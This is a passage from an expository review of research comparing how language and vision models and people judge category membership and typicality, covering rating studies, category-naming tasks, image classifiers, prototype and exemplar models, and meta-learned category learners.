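In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models rated words on 14 dimensions, with ten ratings of each word. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model.

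*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) is closer to the theory of typicality. It compares models' and people's estimates of how likely a member of a category is to have a feature, and how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. Rosch and Mervis's account uses much the same two ingredients. Across models, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for the first estimate and from 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.84 and 0.68, while Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

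Typical events seem harder for models than typical objects. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether models and people agree on which events are typical, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Of 28 combinations of model and prompt, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning exceeded 0.4 on both typical and atypical events, with 0.43 and 0.51. Models may do worse on events because people seldom write down what usually happens, while many texts list birds or describe furniture.

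### Naming a tree

Researchers can also give models the task used to collect production norms, naming members of a category. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh made the same request for 94 other categories and also asked the models to pick any word at all. Each model answered every prompt eight times between July and early October 2026.

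"Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers to the tree question, and "hammer" made up 95% of the tools. "Rose" made up 92% of the flowers, and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. Parikh compared 20 of the categories with norms from American undergraduates around 2004, using only the first item each student wrote. In 18 of them, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The table gives examples.

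| Prompt | Answer | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | oak | 31% | 95% |
| Fruit | orange | 14% | 0.4% |
| Vegetable | tomato | 11% | 0.2% |
| Occupation | doctor | 33% | 32% |
| Country | United States | 66% | 0.2% |

Two of these rows are poor evidence of a mismatch. The students named their own country, and a model has no home country. A model may also leave out the tomato because tomatoes are botanically fruit, but neither reason explains the mismatch for the orange.

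The students each gave one first answer, while every model gave eight, so Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer. For the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is the number of equally common answers that would give the same variety. (Counting only a model's favourite removes some of its variety, but the models' answers were also more concentrated when he counted all eight.)

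A simple explanation would be that models rank items as people do but nearly always choose the top one. Suppose that 31% of people name the oak (a real figure), while 23% name the maple, 17% the pine and the rest many other trees (invented figures). If a model raised these shares to the tenth power before choosing, it would still rank the trees as people do, but it would name the oak 95% of the time and the maple in nearly all the remaining cases. The same kind of exponent, γ, allowed the exemplar model to produce people's near-certain answers in Smith and Minda's experiment.

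But such an exponent never changes the order of the answers, and the models' order differs from people's. Oranges were one of the students' favourite fruits, yet 77% of the models' answers other than "apple" were "mango". The most common answer was the same for models and people in only 5 of the 14 categories. So the models' answers are too concentrated, and in many categories they are concentrated on different items from people's.

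Word frequency does not explain the choices either. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer's share would have averaged 12% rather than 63%.

Part of the concentration comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Parikh tested versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B saved at different stages. The share of its answers that matched the most common ones among the 105 models rose from 23% before this training to 54% after the model had learned from examples of good replies. Even before the training, its probabilities favoured many of the same answers, so this stage seems to have strengthened preferences that the model had learned from text.

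Asking for something unusual did not produce much more variety. In an earlier round with 44 models, 44% of the answers to "Name an unusual fruit" were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan". The wording of the question can matter a great deal. "Diamond" made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% of the answers to "Name a precious stone".

The newest models are not consistently more or less conventional than older ones of the same class. Some consistently favor less common answers. Claude Fable 5, for example, named the mango as a fruit and gouda as a cheese eight times out of eight. These answers differ from those of most other models, but they are no more varied than if it had named the apple every time.

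### One model and many people

Typicality ratings from two runs of ChatGPT agreed much more closely than ratings from two people usually do. Repeating a prompt is therefore like asking the same person again. Averaging ten runs estimates one opinion more precisely but does not show how much people disagree.

Using many different models helps somewhat. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models labeling texts for researchers disagree with one another more about texts that also divide people. Disagreement among models can therefore show which cases are borderline. But Parikh's results suggest that it will often understate how much people disagree, because models from different companies have such similar preferences. For example, three assistants asked to name a tree will probably all say oak.

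### Asking whether an olive is a vehicle

Ratings and lists mostly concern things that belong to the category, or nearly do, so they would not reveal whether a model that ranks vehicles correctly also counts olives as vehicles. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, tested for such errors with questions like "Is an olive a vehicle?" They argue that a model can answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by repeating a pattern from its training data, whereas hardly anyone has written about whether olives are vehicles.

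One study took the items and categories from Rosch and Mervis's study, paired each item with both its own category and the wrong ones, and put the same questions to people and AI systems. The AI systems' answers differed from people's for a range of categories. Some systems classified "words", which Rosch and Mervis had listed among the weapons, as vehicles or clothing. Others counted several vegetables as fruit, or put items from other categories among the weapons.

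Some of these errors are more serious than others. Botanists count tomatoes and pumpkins as fruits, so a model that does the same may be applying a scientific definition where people use the everyday one. Almost any heavy object can serve as a weapon, so a model that classifies a chair as a weapon may be answering whether it could be used as one rather than whether it is one. It is much harder to find a sense in which words are clothing. A model might have learned this from figurative phrases such as "thoughts clothed in words", but people know those phrases too and do not conclude that words are clothing.

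People also give inconsistent answers about category membership, but only for some items. *Concepts Don't Work That Way* quotes Murphy's account of McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment, in which some people changed their minds about whether an olive is a fruit but nobody did about whether a rose is an animal. In Hampton's threshold model, an olive would lie in the borderline region for fruit but far below the lower bound for vehicles. A system that accepts words as vehicles either sets this bound very differently from people or uses a measure of similarity unlike theirs.

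## Predicting how people categorise images

Photographs let researchers ask how typical an individual object is, such as a particular teapot, whereas words only let them ask about kinds of things, such as robins among birds. Vision models do much better on individual pictures than on kinds of things, which they rank poorly. Even CLIP's rankings of kinds had an average correlation of only 0.27 with category norms.

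### Scores from image classifiers

*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) compares people's typicality ratings with the outputs of three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs with 1,000 labels. The researchers collected 16 new photographs for each of eight categories, including bananas, pillows and teapots. They avoided ImageNet photographs because a network might score one as typical just because it had been trained on it. Thirty people rated how well each picture fitted their idea of the category, following Rosch and Mervis's instructions.

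The researchers tested both the raw score for a label such as "teapot" and its probability, which also depends on the scores for the other 999 labels. If people rate an item as less typical when it resembles another category, as Rosch and Mervis found, the probability should predict their ratings better, but using it instead of the raw score made little difference.

| Classifier | Mean ρ, probability | Mean ρ, raw score |
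|---|---|---|
| OverFeat | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| AlexNet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.63 | 0.69 |

This test is confounded because training a network to tell categories apart already lowers the raw scores of pictures that resemble members of other categories.

An older method that counts simple local patterns in a picture reached only 0.28, although it also learned from ImageNet. Better classifiers did not always predict typicality better. GoogLeNet and AlexNet predicted it about equally well, although GoogLeNet's error rate in the ImageNet competition was 6.7%, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet.

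Ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.92, which implies a noise ceiling of about 0.98, so the networks left much of the predictable variation unexplained. For teapots, the networks' correlations with people's ratings were only 0.38, 0.21 and 0.07. OverFeat did best on bananas, at 0.82, but it rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly as the perfect yellow ones that people preferred. Lake and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the bananas with an ideal, as in Barsalou's research on diet foods. OverFeat also preferred decorative couch pillows to bed pillows, perhaps because it learned what is typical from ImageNet, which contains surprisingly few bed pillows.

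Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, tested similarity instead of typicality. They used six sets of 120 photographs, five from single domains such as animals and one mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set, with ten ratings for every possible pair. To compute the similarity of pictures a and b, the researchers took the numbers in a late layer of a classifier (its features), multiplied the corresponding ones and added up the results:

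similarity = w₁ × a₁ × b₁ + w₂ × a₂ × b₂ + …

They first set every weight w to 1, then chose the weights that best predicted people's ratings, much as the generalized context model adjusts attention. The table shows the share of the variance in those ratings that the best classifier, VGG, explained.

| Pictures | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new pairs | Fitted weights, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
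| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% |
| Cars | 51% | 79% | 58% |
| Fruit | 27% | 53% | 36% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% |
| Mixed | 37% | 72% | 54% |

The middle column overstates the improvement because the pairs used to test the weights, though new, contain pictures that had already appeared in other pairs during fitting. The last column, for entirely new pictures, still shows an improvement in every set.

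The classifier's features therefore contain much of the information people use, but don't weight it as people do. The right weights also depend on the domain. Weights fitted to animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture and 11% for fruit, less than equal weights did. This supports Murphy and Medin's objection to similarity.

Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to five of the sets carried over well to the sixth, explaining 53% to 63% of the variance. These figures are hard to interpret because weights fitted to the other five sets explained more of the variance for fruit (63%) than weights fitted to fruit itself (53%).

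Besides ratings, the fitted weights predicted how well people learned categories. The researchers grouped new pictures into categories using either the equal or the fitted weights, then asked people to learn the categories by trial and error. People were more accurate at learning the categories made with the fitted weights.

### Half a million judgements of small pictures

These studies tested a network's own scores and similarities. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) instead used networks to supply the features for prototype and exemplar models. Those models had previously been tested mostly on simple artificial items.

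Their pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They enlarged 10,000 of these, 1,000 from each of ten categories. Four categories were vehicles (airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks) and six were animals (birds, cats, dogs, horses, deer and frogs). Each of 2,570 people sorted 200 pictures by clicking one of the ten labels. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per picture. People chose the official label 95% of the time and most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and automobiles with trucks.

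The researchers compared five kinds of features:

- the raw pixels
- the directions of edges in each part of the picture
- features from BiGAN, a network that learned to generate pictures without using labels
- features from AlexNet, which classified 82% of the pictures correctly
- features from DenseNet, a newer classifier, which got 93% right

With each kind, they fitted prototype and exemplar models. The simplest prototype model weighted all features equally, a second fitted one weight per feature, and a third fitted separate weights for each category. The exemplar model could also have one weight per feature. All the models included the exponent γ. They tested the models on pictures they had not used to fit the weights.

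The choice of features mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both kinds of model predicted people's choices well with features from AlexNet or DenseNet and poorly with the other three sets of features. BiGAN has the same general type of architecture as AlexNet and DenseNet but did not learn from labels, so its poor result suggests that learning from labels made the two classifiers' features better at predicting people's choices.

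The psychological models helped most with ambiguous pictures. People largely agreed on about 8,800 pictures, and DenseNet's own probabilities predicted their answers on these as well as the best psychological models did. The psychological models did better than DenseNet on the other 1,200 or so. The best prototype model also predicted people's second most common answer 3% more often than DenseNet did.

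The successful models' advantage may come from learning from people's answers, which a network could also do. These models had many weights fitted to human choices, whereas the researchers adjusted only γ for DenseNet's own output. The prototype model with equal weights did not show the same improvement. The result therefore does not show that people used prototypes or exemplars on the ambiguous pictures.

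The most surprising result was that prototype models with fitted weights did about as well as exemplar models with all five kinds of features, since exemplar models have usually done better in laboratory experiments. An earlier version of the paper, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), concluded that prototype models did better.

### How extra dimensions help prototypes

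Battleday and colleagues used a simulation to find out why. They generated artificial categories at random, varying the number of features (the dimensions of the space) and the number of training examples. Each of the simplest categories formed a single cloud around one centre. Each of the most complex consisted of two clouds paired at random, so members of one category could lie between members of the other. The exemplar model classified the complex categories more accurately when there were few dimensions and many examples, but the two models were equally accurate when there were many dimensions.

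For example, suppose that size is the only feature, with small dogs at 0, house cats at 2, large dogs at 4 and tigers at 6. The average dog is then at 2, where the house cats are, and the average cat is at 4, where the large dogs are. A prototype model therefore puts house cats with the dogs and large dogs with the cats. An exemplar model gets all four groups right, because each group is closest to its own stored members.

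Now suppose that there are four features and that each group scores 1 on a different one and 0 on the rest.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large dogs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House cats | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tigers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Average dog* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average cat* | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we add up the differences across features, small dogs are at a distance of 1 from the average dog and 2 from the average cat. Every other group is also at a distance of 1 from its own category's average and 2 from the other's, so the prototype model now gets everything right too. It would do so even if small dogs and tigers formed one category and large dogs and house cats the other. Much the same is true of groups placed at random in a space with many dimensions, because they tend to be about equally far apart.

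The simulation measured how often the models were right, not how well they predicted people's categorisations. It explains why such data may be unable to distinguish the two theories, but it doesn't show that people use prototypes.

Another reason for caution is that AlexNet's and DenseNet's features suit some prototype models by design. The last step of a classifier adds up weighted features to score each label, so the boundary between any two categories is flat, and training changes the features until such boundaries work. A prototype model with the same weights for every category also draws flat boundaries. Battleday and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the prototype models also did about as well as the exemplar model on pixels and edge directions, which nobody designed for flat boundaries. This reply is weaker than it seems, because none of the models predicted people well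 with those features.

Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, raised two further objections. First, the distance formula in the best prototype models had ten times as many adjustable weights as the exemplar model's formula. Second, nobody knew which cats and trucks the participants had seen before, so the "exemplars" were not their actual memories. The first objection does not apply to the prototype model with one weight per feature, which also did about as well as the exemplar model.

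In their own experiment, which controlled what people had seen, an exemplar model fitted much better. People also classified slightly altered copies of rocks they had studied more accurately than other new rocks. A prototype model does not predict this, because both kinds of new rock were about equally far from the category averages. A test like this can distinguish the theories even when their overall fits are similar.

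In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (2020), Singh, Peterson and colleagues dealt with the problem of borrowed features by training the features and the category model together. They replaced the last step of a classifier with a set of centres for each category. Using one centre per category gives a prototype model, and using 5,000 per category, one for each training picture, gives a version of an exemplar model. After training the networks only on ordinary single labels, the researchers compared the networks' probabilities with people's choices in CIFAR-10H.

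They measured the error by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises misplaced confidence. If 60% of people say "dog" and 40% "cat", a network that gives the same probabilities has an error of 0.67, while one that gives "dog" a probability of 99% has an error of 1.85. The table gives the average errors for two network architectures.

| Category model | All-CNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.88 |
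| One centre per category | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Several centres | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 centres | 0.57 | 0.74 |

For All-CNN, about ten centres per category matched people best, which supports theories between the prototype and exemplar extremes, but ResNet showed no such advantage over a single centre. The 5,000 centres can also move away from the training pictures as the network learns, so they are not quite memories of those pictures. A clearer result came from 90 All-CNN networks, whose accuracy had essentially no relation to how well they matched people. As with GoogLeNet and typicality, greater accuracy did not make a classifier more human-like.

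### Maps from people's choices and models' ratings

Features from a classifier are only a stand-in for how people see things. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, built a space from human judgements alone. They showed people photographs of three objects and asked which was the odd one out. They collected about 1.45 million of these choices, covering 1,854 kinds of objects, and looked for a short list of numbers for each object that would predict people's choices.

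The final lists had 49 numbers, none of them negative. Many have an obvious meaning, such as how much something is an animal, is made of metal or is red. To calculate how similar two objects are, the model multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the products. The more similar two objects are, the more likely people are to choose the third as the odd one out. The model predicted 63.7% of choices about new trios. Because people disagree, no model could have exceeded about 67.3%.

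This space only partly reproduces typicality gradients. Zheng and colleagues compared each object with the average of its category and correlated the results with several published typicality norms combined. The median correlation across nine categories was 0.55. It was 0.69 for weapons and 0.67 for vehicles, but 0.34 for tools and −0.14 for animals. Two sets of embeddings learned from text did about as well, with medians of 0.52 and 0.56.

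A model's embeddings can therefore correlate only modestly with typicality even if they capture human similarity judgements fairly well. One likely reason is that the researchers chose the trios at random, so people rarely compared three animals or three tools. When people compared items within one category, as in Rosch and Mervis's research, the items with high family resemblance did lie near the centre.

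Collecting enough comparisons within a category from people is expensive. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that accept both pictures and text could provide them instead. They asked models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 9, the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs, 12 of each of 30 types. For CLIP and the classifier ResNet-50, which can't answer questions, they used distances between embeddings. They turned each set of similarities into an eight-dimensional map and compared it with an existing map based on people's ratings.

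GPT-4o's map closely matched the human one on lightness (a correlation of 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but not on how red or green a rock is (0.32). That last correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used ten dimensions instead of eight, so the information was present but the smaller map had not captured it.

The researchers then used each map in the generalized context model to predict how people in an earlier experiment had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten types. The table shows the percentage of variance the model explained. For the last column, the researchers also added people's ratings of five features that help to identify the types, such as holes and green colouring, and allowed the model's attention weights to vary.

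| Source of the map | Map alone | With five rated features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 92.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| People | 83.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4 | 89.4 |
| CLIP | 72.9 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o's map predicted people's decisions better than the map based on human ratings. Sanders and colleagues think this is because human ratings are noisy. Most pairs had only one or two ratings, so GPT-4o outperformed a sparse sample of human judgements, not everything people know about how rocks look.

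Alternatively, GPT-4o may have recognised some of the rocks. If it rated two pieces of granite as more similar because it had identified both as granite, its map would help to predict how people sort rocks into types without better capturing how the rocks look to them. The last column fits this explanation, because GPT-4o's lead over the human map shrank from 6 percentage points to less than 1 once the model had the five features that help to identify the types.

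As with words, asking for ratings worked better than measuring distances between embeddings, though the comparison again involves different models. The study fitted only an exemplar model, so it does not show whether a prototype model would have done as well. It also covers only rocks, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models.

### Blurred pictures and borderline cases

People disagree about how to categorise CIFAR-10H images mainly because the pictures are so small. Battleday and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since people would agree about nearly all clear photographs of cats and trucks. They also acknowledged that low resolution is "akin to removing information".

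Someone who cannot tell whether a blurred animal is a cat or a dog still thinks it is one or the other, and a sharper photograph would settle which. By contrast, people can see a bookend clearly and still disagree about whether it is furniture. A model that predicts people's choices in CIFAR-10H has learned which things people confuse when they cannot see well. This is a similarity to people, but it does not show that the model's categories have human-like boundaries.

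The choices also measure typicality only indirectly. Everyone might label a clear picture of an ostrich "bird", because the other nine labels fit even worse. People were unanimous about 34% of the pictures. Typicality probably affects choices about the other pictures somewhat, since a dog that looks rather like a cat will be easier to mistake for one when blurred. Researchers would need typicality ratings of the same pictures to measure this effect.

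Other researchers have made pictures that are ambiguous for reasons other than resolution. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 300 pictures of animals between a duck and a rabbit, mixing the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in proportions from 30% to 70% rabbit. They asked people which of the two animals they saw, and took the answers of eight ImageNet classifiers from the probabilities the classifiers assigned to the two animals.

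Both people and classifiers moved smoothly from "duck" to "rabbit" as the proportion of rabbit rose, but the classifiers tended to switch at a lower proportion than people did, and most switched more abruptly. Pictures between an elephant and a rabbit gave broadly similar results. The boundaries can be compared because people and classifiers saw the same pictures, but the halfway point of the mixture can't be treated as the correct boundary because it depends on the embeddings used to make the pictures.

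Reznik and colleagues designed pictures to make classifiers disagree, and people said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing about them. When the researchers took into account people's confidence and the strength of each classifier's preference, two of the four classifiers matched people weakly and the other two showed no match.

Both studies avoid the problem of missing detail, but an animal halfway between a duck and a rabbit is not a borderline member of a real category. Labov's drawings of vessels between a cup and a bowl are closer to real borderline cases, because real vessels vary in the same way and people could see exactly what they were asked to name.

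## Experiments that teach models new categories or change the context

Most comparisons between people and networks use models that have already learned the categories being tested, such as birds and teapots. Psychologists learned a good deal about people by teaching them made-up categories and by changing the context in which they judged familiar ones. Some researchers now do the same with models.

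### Training a network to learn categories

People in a category-learning experiment start with a lifetime of practice at sorting things. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to give a small network similar practice. They had Claude 2, a language model Anthropic released in 2023, write the practice problems. In one prompt, they asked for the names of features and of two categories, and one of the answers was sodium, fat and protein for telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones. In a second prompt, they asked for 100 foods, each with a number for every feature and the right label. The researchers collected sets of about 10,000 problems this way.

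The network receives the items in a problem one at a time and predicts each item's category from the earlier items and their correct answers. The researchers adjusted its weights over 500,000 rounds of training to improve these predictions, then froze the weights. The frozen network can still learn a new category because the earlier items and answers are part of its input. The researchers call the network ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference".

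They also trained the same kind of network on two other sets of problems. A "linear" network was trained on categories that a weighted sum of the features can separate. Another was trained on categories with irregular boundaries, produced by randomly generated networks. If ERMI resembles people more than these networks do, the difference should come from its training problems.

One test was a classic 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard and his colleagues, in which people sort eight shapes that are triangles or squares, large or small, and black or white. In type 1 problems, a single feature, such as colour, determines the category. In type 2, black triangles and white squares might belong together, so neither colour nor shape helps alone. Types 3 to 5 combine a rule with exceptions, and in type 6 people have to memorise every shape. People find type 1 easiest and type 6 hardest. Their average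 error was 3.2% for type 2 and between 6.1% and 7.5% for types 3 to 5.

For ERMI, too, type 1 was easiest and type 6 hardest, with the others in between. For the linear network, type 2 was as hard as type 6, and type 4 was easier than type 3, which makes sense given its training. In a type 4 problem, one category might contain the small black triangle and the three shapes that differ from it in one feature, so counting the features a shape shares with that triangle always gives the right answer. No weighted sum of the features can solve type 2 or type 3.

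The researchers then gave the networks Smith and Minda's task, which includes the exceptions, and fitted prototype and exemplar models to the networks' choices. In the human data, the prototype model fits better at first and the exemplar model fits better later. The two models fitted the linear network's choices about equally well throughout. They also fitted ERMI's choices about equally well at the beginning, but the exemplar model fitted better from the second block of 56 trials.

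ERMI therefore reproduces people's growing reliance on exemplars but not the earlier stage, in which students treated the exceptions as if they followed the general pattern. Jagadish and colleagues think this is because ERMI learns faster than people. It could have passed through a prototype stage within the first block, but the fits show no evidence of one.

The researchers also had to make ERMI's choices much noisier to match people's. They used a parameter that, in its usual form, works like the exponent γ in the exemplar model. At 1 it leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it makes both answers equally likely. The best-fitting value averaged 0.09 in this task. At that value, a network that assigns an answer a probability of 99% gives it only 60% of the time.

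A third test used the 5-4 design. People put three of the seven new items mostly in category A and four mostly in B. ERMI matched people on six of them and favored neither category for the seventh. It again needed less practice, showing this pattern after two blocks, while people needed 16 or more. The linear network put all but one of the new items in B.

Finally, the researchers compared how well different models predicted individual people's choices, and no single model was best for most people in either of two experiments. In a repeat of Shepard's experiment with types 1 to 4, ERMI was the best model for an estimated 43% of people, an older model that sorts items into clusters for 41%, and the generalized context model for at most 1%. In a repeat of Smith and Minda's experiment, ERMI was best for 32%, the generalized context model for 24%, and a model that uses rules for 20%.

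Claude 2 matched people less closely than ERMI did when it took the tests itself. It soon made almost no errors on most of Shepard's problems, but unlike people, it made more errors on type 2 than on types 3, 4 and 5. In Smith and Minda's task, its choices were entirely exemplar-like after the second block. A language model can apparently write realistic problems without learning from them as people do, though Claude 2 is several generations old.

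Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, report 15 experiments, which include the same category results as well as tests of predicting numbers and choosing between options. They conclude that much of human learning may be an adaptation to the problems people meet in everyday life. The comparison between networks gives this some support, because the network that practised on irregular boundaries was the best model for only 5% of people in the repeat of Shepard's experiment, so practice with complicated categories is not enough.

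It is less certain that Claude's problems resemble everyday life. The researchers compared them with 28 real datasets used as machine-learning benchmarks. A simple classifier reached about 75% accuracy on both, compared with almost 100% on the linear problems. But the average correlation between features was 0.11 in Claude's problems and 0.21 in the real datasets. People also don't learn everyday categories, such as dogs, from tables of numbers. ERMI never receives the words "sodium" or "healthy", so it cannot use the background knowledge about food that helps people learn a category much faster.

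### Examples and rules in GPT-J

A category can also consist of words that behave alike. English speakers turn "available" into "availability" but "selfish" into "selfishness", so in effect they sort adjectives into those that take *-ity* and those that take *-ness*. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model chooses between the suffixes by rules or by similarity to words it has seen.

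The researchers chose GPT-J, an open model from 2021, because its training text is public, which let them fit two other models to the same words that GPT-J had learned from. One was a rule learner, which finds patterns such as "add *-ity* after *-tive*" and records how reliable each one is. The other was the generalized context model, which compares a new adjective with stored ones that are spelled or pronounced similarly.

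The test words were 200 invented adjectives, such as "cormasive" and "friquish", that never occur in the training text. The researchers measured which of the two nouns GPT-J made more probable, using 12 prompts. They also fitted each cognitive model in two versions, counting each word either once or as many times as it occurs in the text. In a preprint of the same title, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) report the percentage of cases in which each version agreed with GPT-J.

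| Adjectives ending in | Rules, each word once | Rules, each occurrence | Exemplars, each word once | Exemplars, each occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the theories, because *-able* and *-ish* are so regular that every model gives the same answer. With the less regular endings, the exemplar model that counts every occurrence did best, but only by a small margin. For *-ive*, it was not reliably better than the rule model that counts every occurrence, and the exemplar model that counts each word once did worse than either rule model. Even the best model disagreed with GPT-J on roughly 30% of these adjectives, compared with 50% for guessing.

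The invented word "pepulative" shows how the versions differ. Among real adjectives ending in *-lative*, 88 have a noun in *-ity* and 27 have one in *-ness*. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26. The exemplar model therefore chooses *-ity* if each word counts once and *-ness* if each occurrence counts. GPT-J preferred *-ness*, like the version that counts each occurrence.

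The regular words provide better evidence against rules. Someone with a rule for *-ish* can produce "selfishness" without having stored it, so how often they have come across the word should not matter. But GPT-J's preferences depended on how often individual words occurred, even for regular endings. This also counts against a mixed theory, in which the model uses rules for regular words and stored examples for the rest.

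People did the same task, according to the University of Oxford's press release *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*. The title names ChatGPT, but the study is mainly about GPT-J. According to the preprint, people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, while language models generalise from how often the words occur, which makes the models' predictions worse. Janet Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, told Ravindran (2025), in *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert*, that the models' failure to build a human-like mental dictionary was "very striking" and probably contributes to their need for so much training text.

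So GPT-J generalises by similarity, as people do, but unlike people it gives more weight to words that occur more often. If a model learned about birds in the same way, the birds that texts mention most would have the most influence on its idea of a bird, however unusual they are. Its typicality judgements would then match people's poorly, since word frequency barely correlates with people's ratings. But the study is about word endings, and a model may treat meanings differently. The exemplar model's good fit also doesn't show that GPT-J keeps separate records of words.

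### Extending a new word from three pictures

If someone points at three Dalmatians and calls each one a "fep", most adults will not call a turtle a fep, but most will if the three examples are different kinds of animals. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, tested whether similarity between pictures can explain this difference. The human data come from 12 online experiments that Molly Lewis and Michael Frank published in 2018. The 520 adults in these experiments saw one or three pictures with an invented word, then looked through 24 other pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles and chose everything else the word could name.

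Vera took embeddings of the same pictures from eight trained vision models and measured how far each test picture was from the average of the teaching pictures. In all eight, people were less likely to extend a word to pictures further from this average. An untrained network gave the same result, so the result does not depend entirely on what the models learned. It became weaker when the analysis allowed the effect of distance to vary from picture to picture, but five of the eight models still showed it reliably.

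Distance does not explain the effect of the examples, though. Adults extended the word to other kinds of animal, vegetable or vehicle 1% of the time after seeing three pictures of the same subtype, such as Dalmatians, and 77% of the time after seeing pictures of three different kinds. Yet in one of the models, the average distance between these test pictures and the teaching pictures only fell from 0.89 to 0.85. Distances to the individual teaching pictures did not explain the effect either.

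A common explanation is that people reason about why they were shown these examples. Suppose "fep" means "animal" and one animal picture in 100 shows a Dalmatian. The chance that three pictures picked at random all show Dalmatians is then one in a million, so the word probably means something narrower. This account, which Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum developed in 2007, treats the examples as evidence about what the speaker means, as well as items to compare new objects with.

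Vera also turned each vision model into a simple word learner. The learner accepts a new picture if it is at least as typical as the least typical teaching picture. It measures how typical each teaching picture is by comparing it with the other two, so varied examples lead it to accept more new pictures. The table shows how often adults and some of the learners extended a word. The last column covers pictures from the wrong group, such as vehicles after three teaching pictures of animals.

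| Learner | After three of one subtype | After three of one basic kind (such as dogs) | After three different kinds | Wrong group, after three different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1% | 2% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0% | 25% | 83% | 0% |
| DINOv2-base | 0% | 50% | 83% | 42% |
| CVCL, trained on one child's head-camera videos | 0% | 50% | 92% | 29% |
| OpenCLIP | 0% | 0% | 50% | 2% |
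| SigLIP | 0% | 0% | 42% | 17% |
| Untrained network | 8% | 75% | 75% | 79% |

DINOv2-base and the vision transformer accepted the same number of pictures from the right group, but DINOv2-base also accepted many from the wrong groups. For example, adults chose a picture of a turtle in 431 of 600 sessions after seeing three different animals, but in only one session after seeing three different vehicles. DINOv2-base accepted the turtle in both cases, while the vision transformer rejected it in both.

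Vera also emphasises that if a learner has to use the same similarity threshold after narrow and broad teaching, even the best threshold in the best model raises acceptance by only 67 percentage points, compared with 76 for adults. But this gap is only about one of the 12 relevant pictures, and people have no reason to keep the same threshold.

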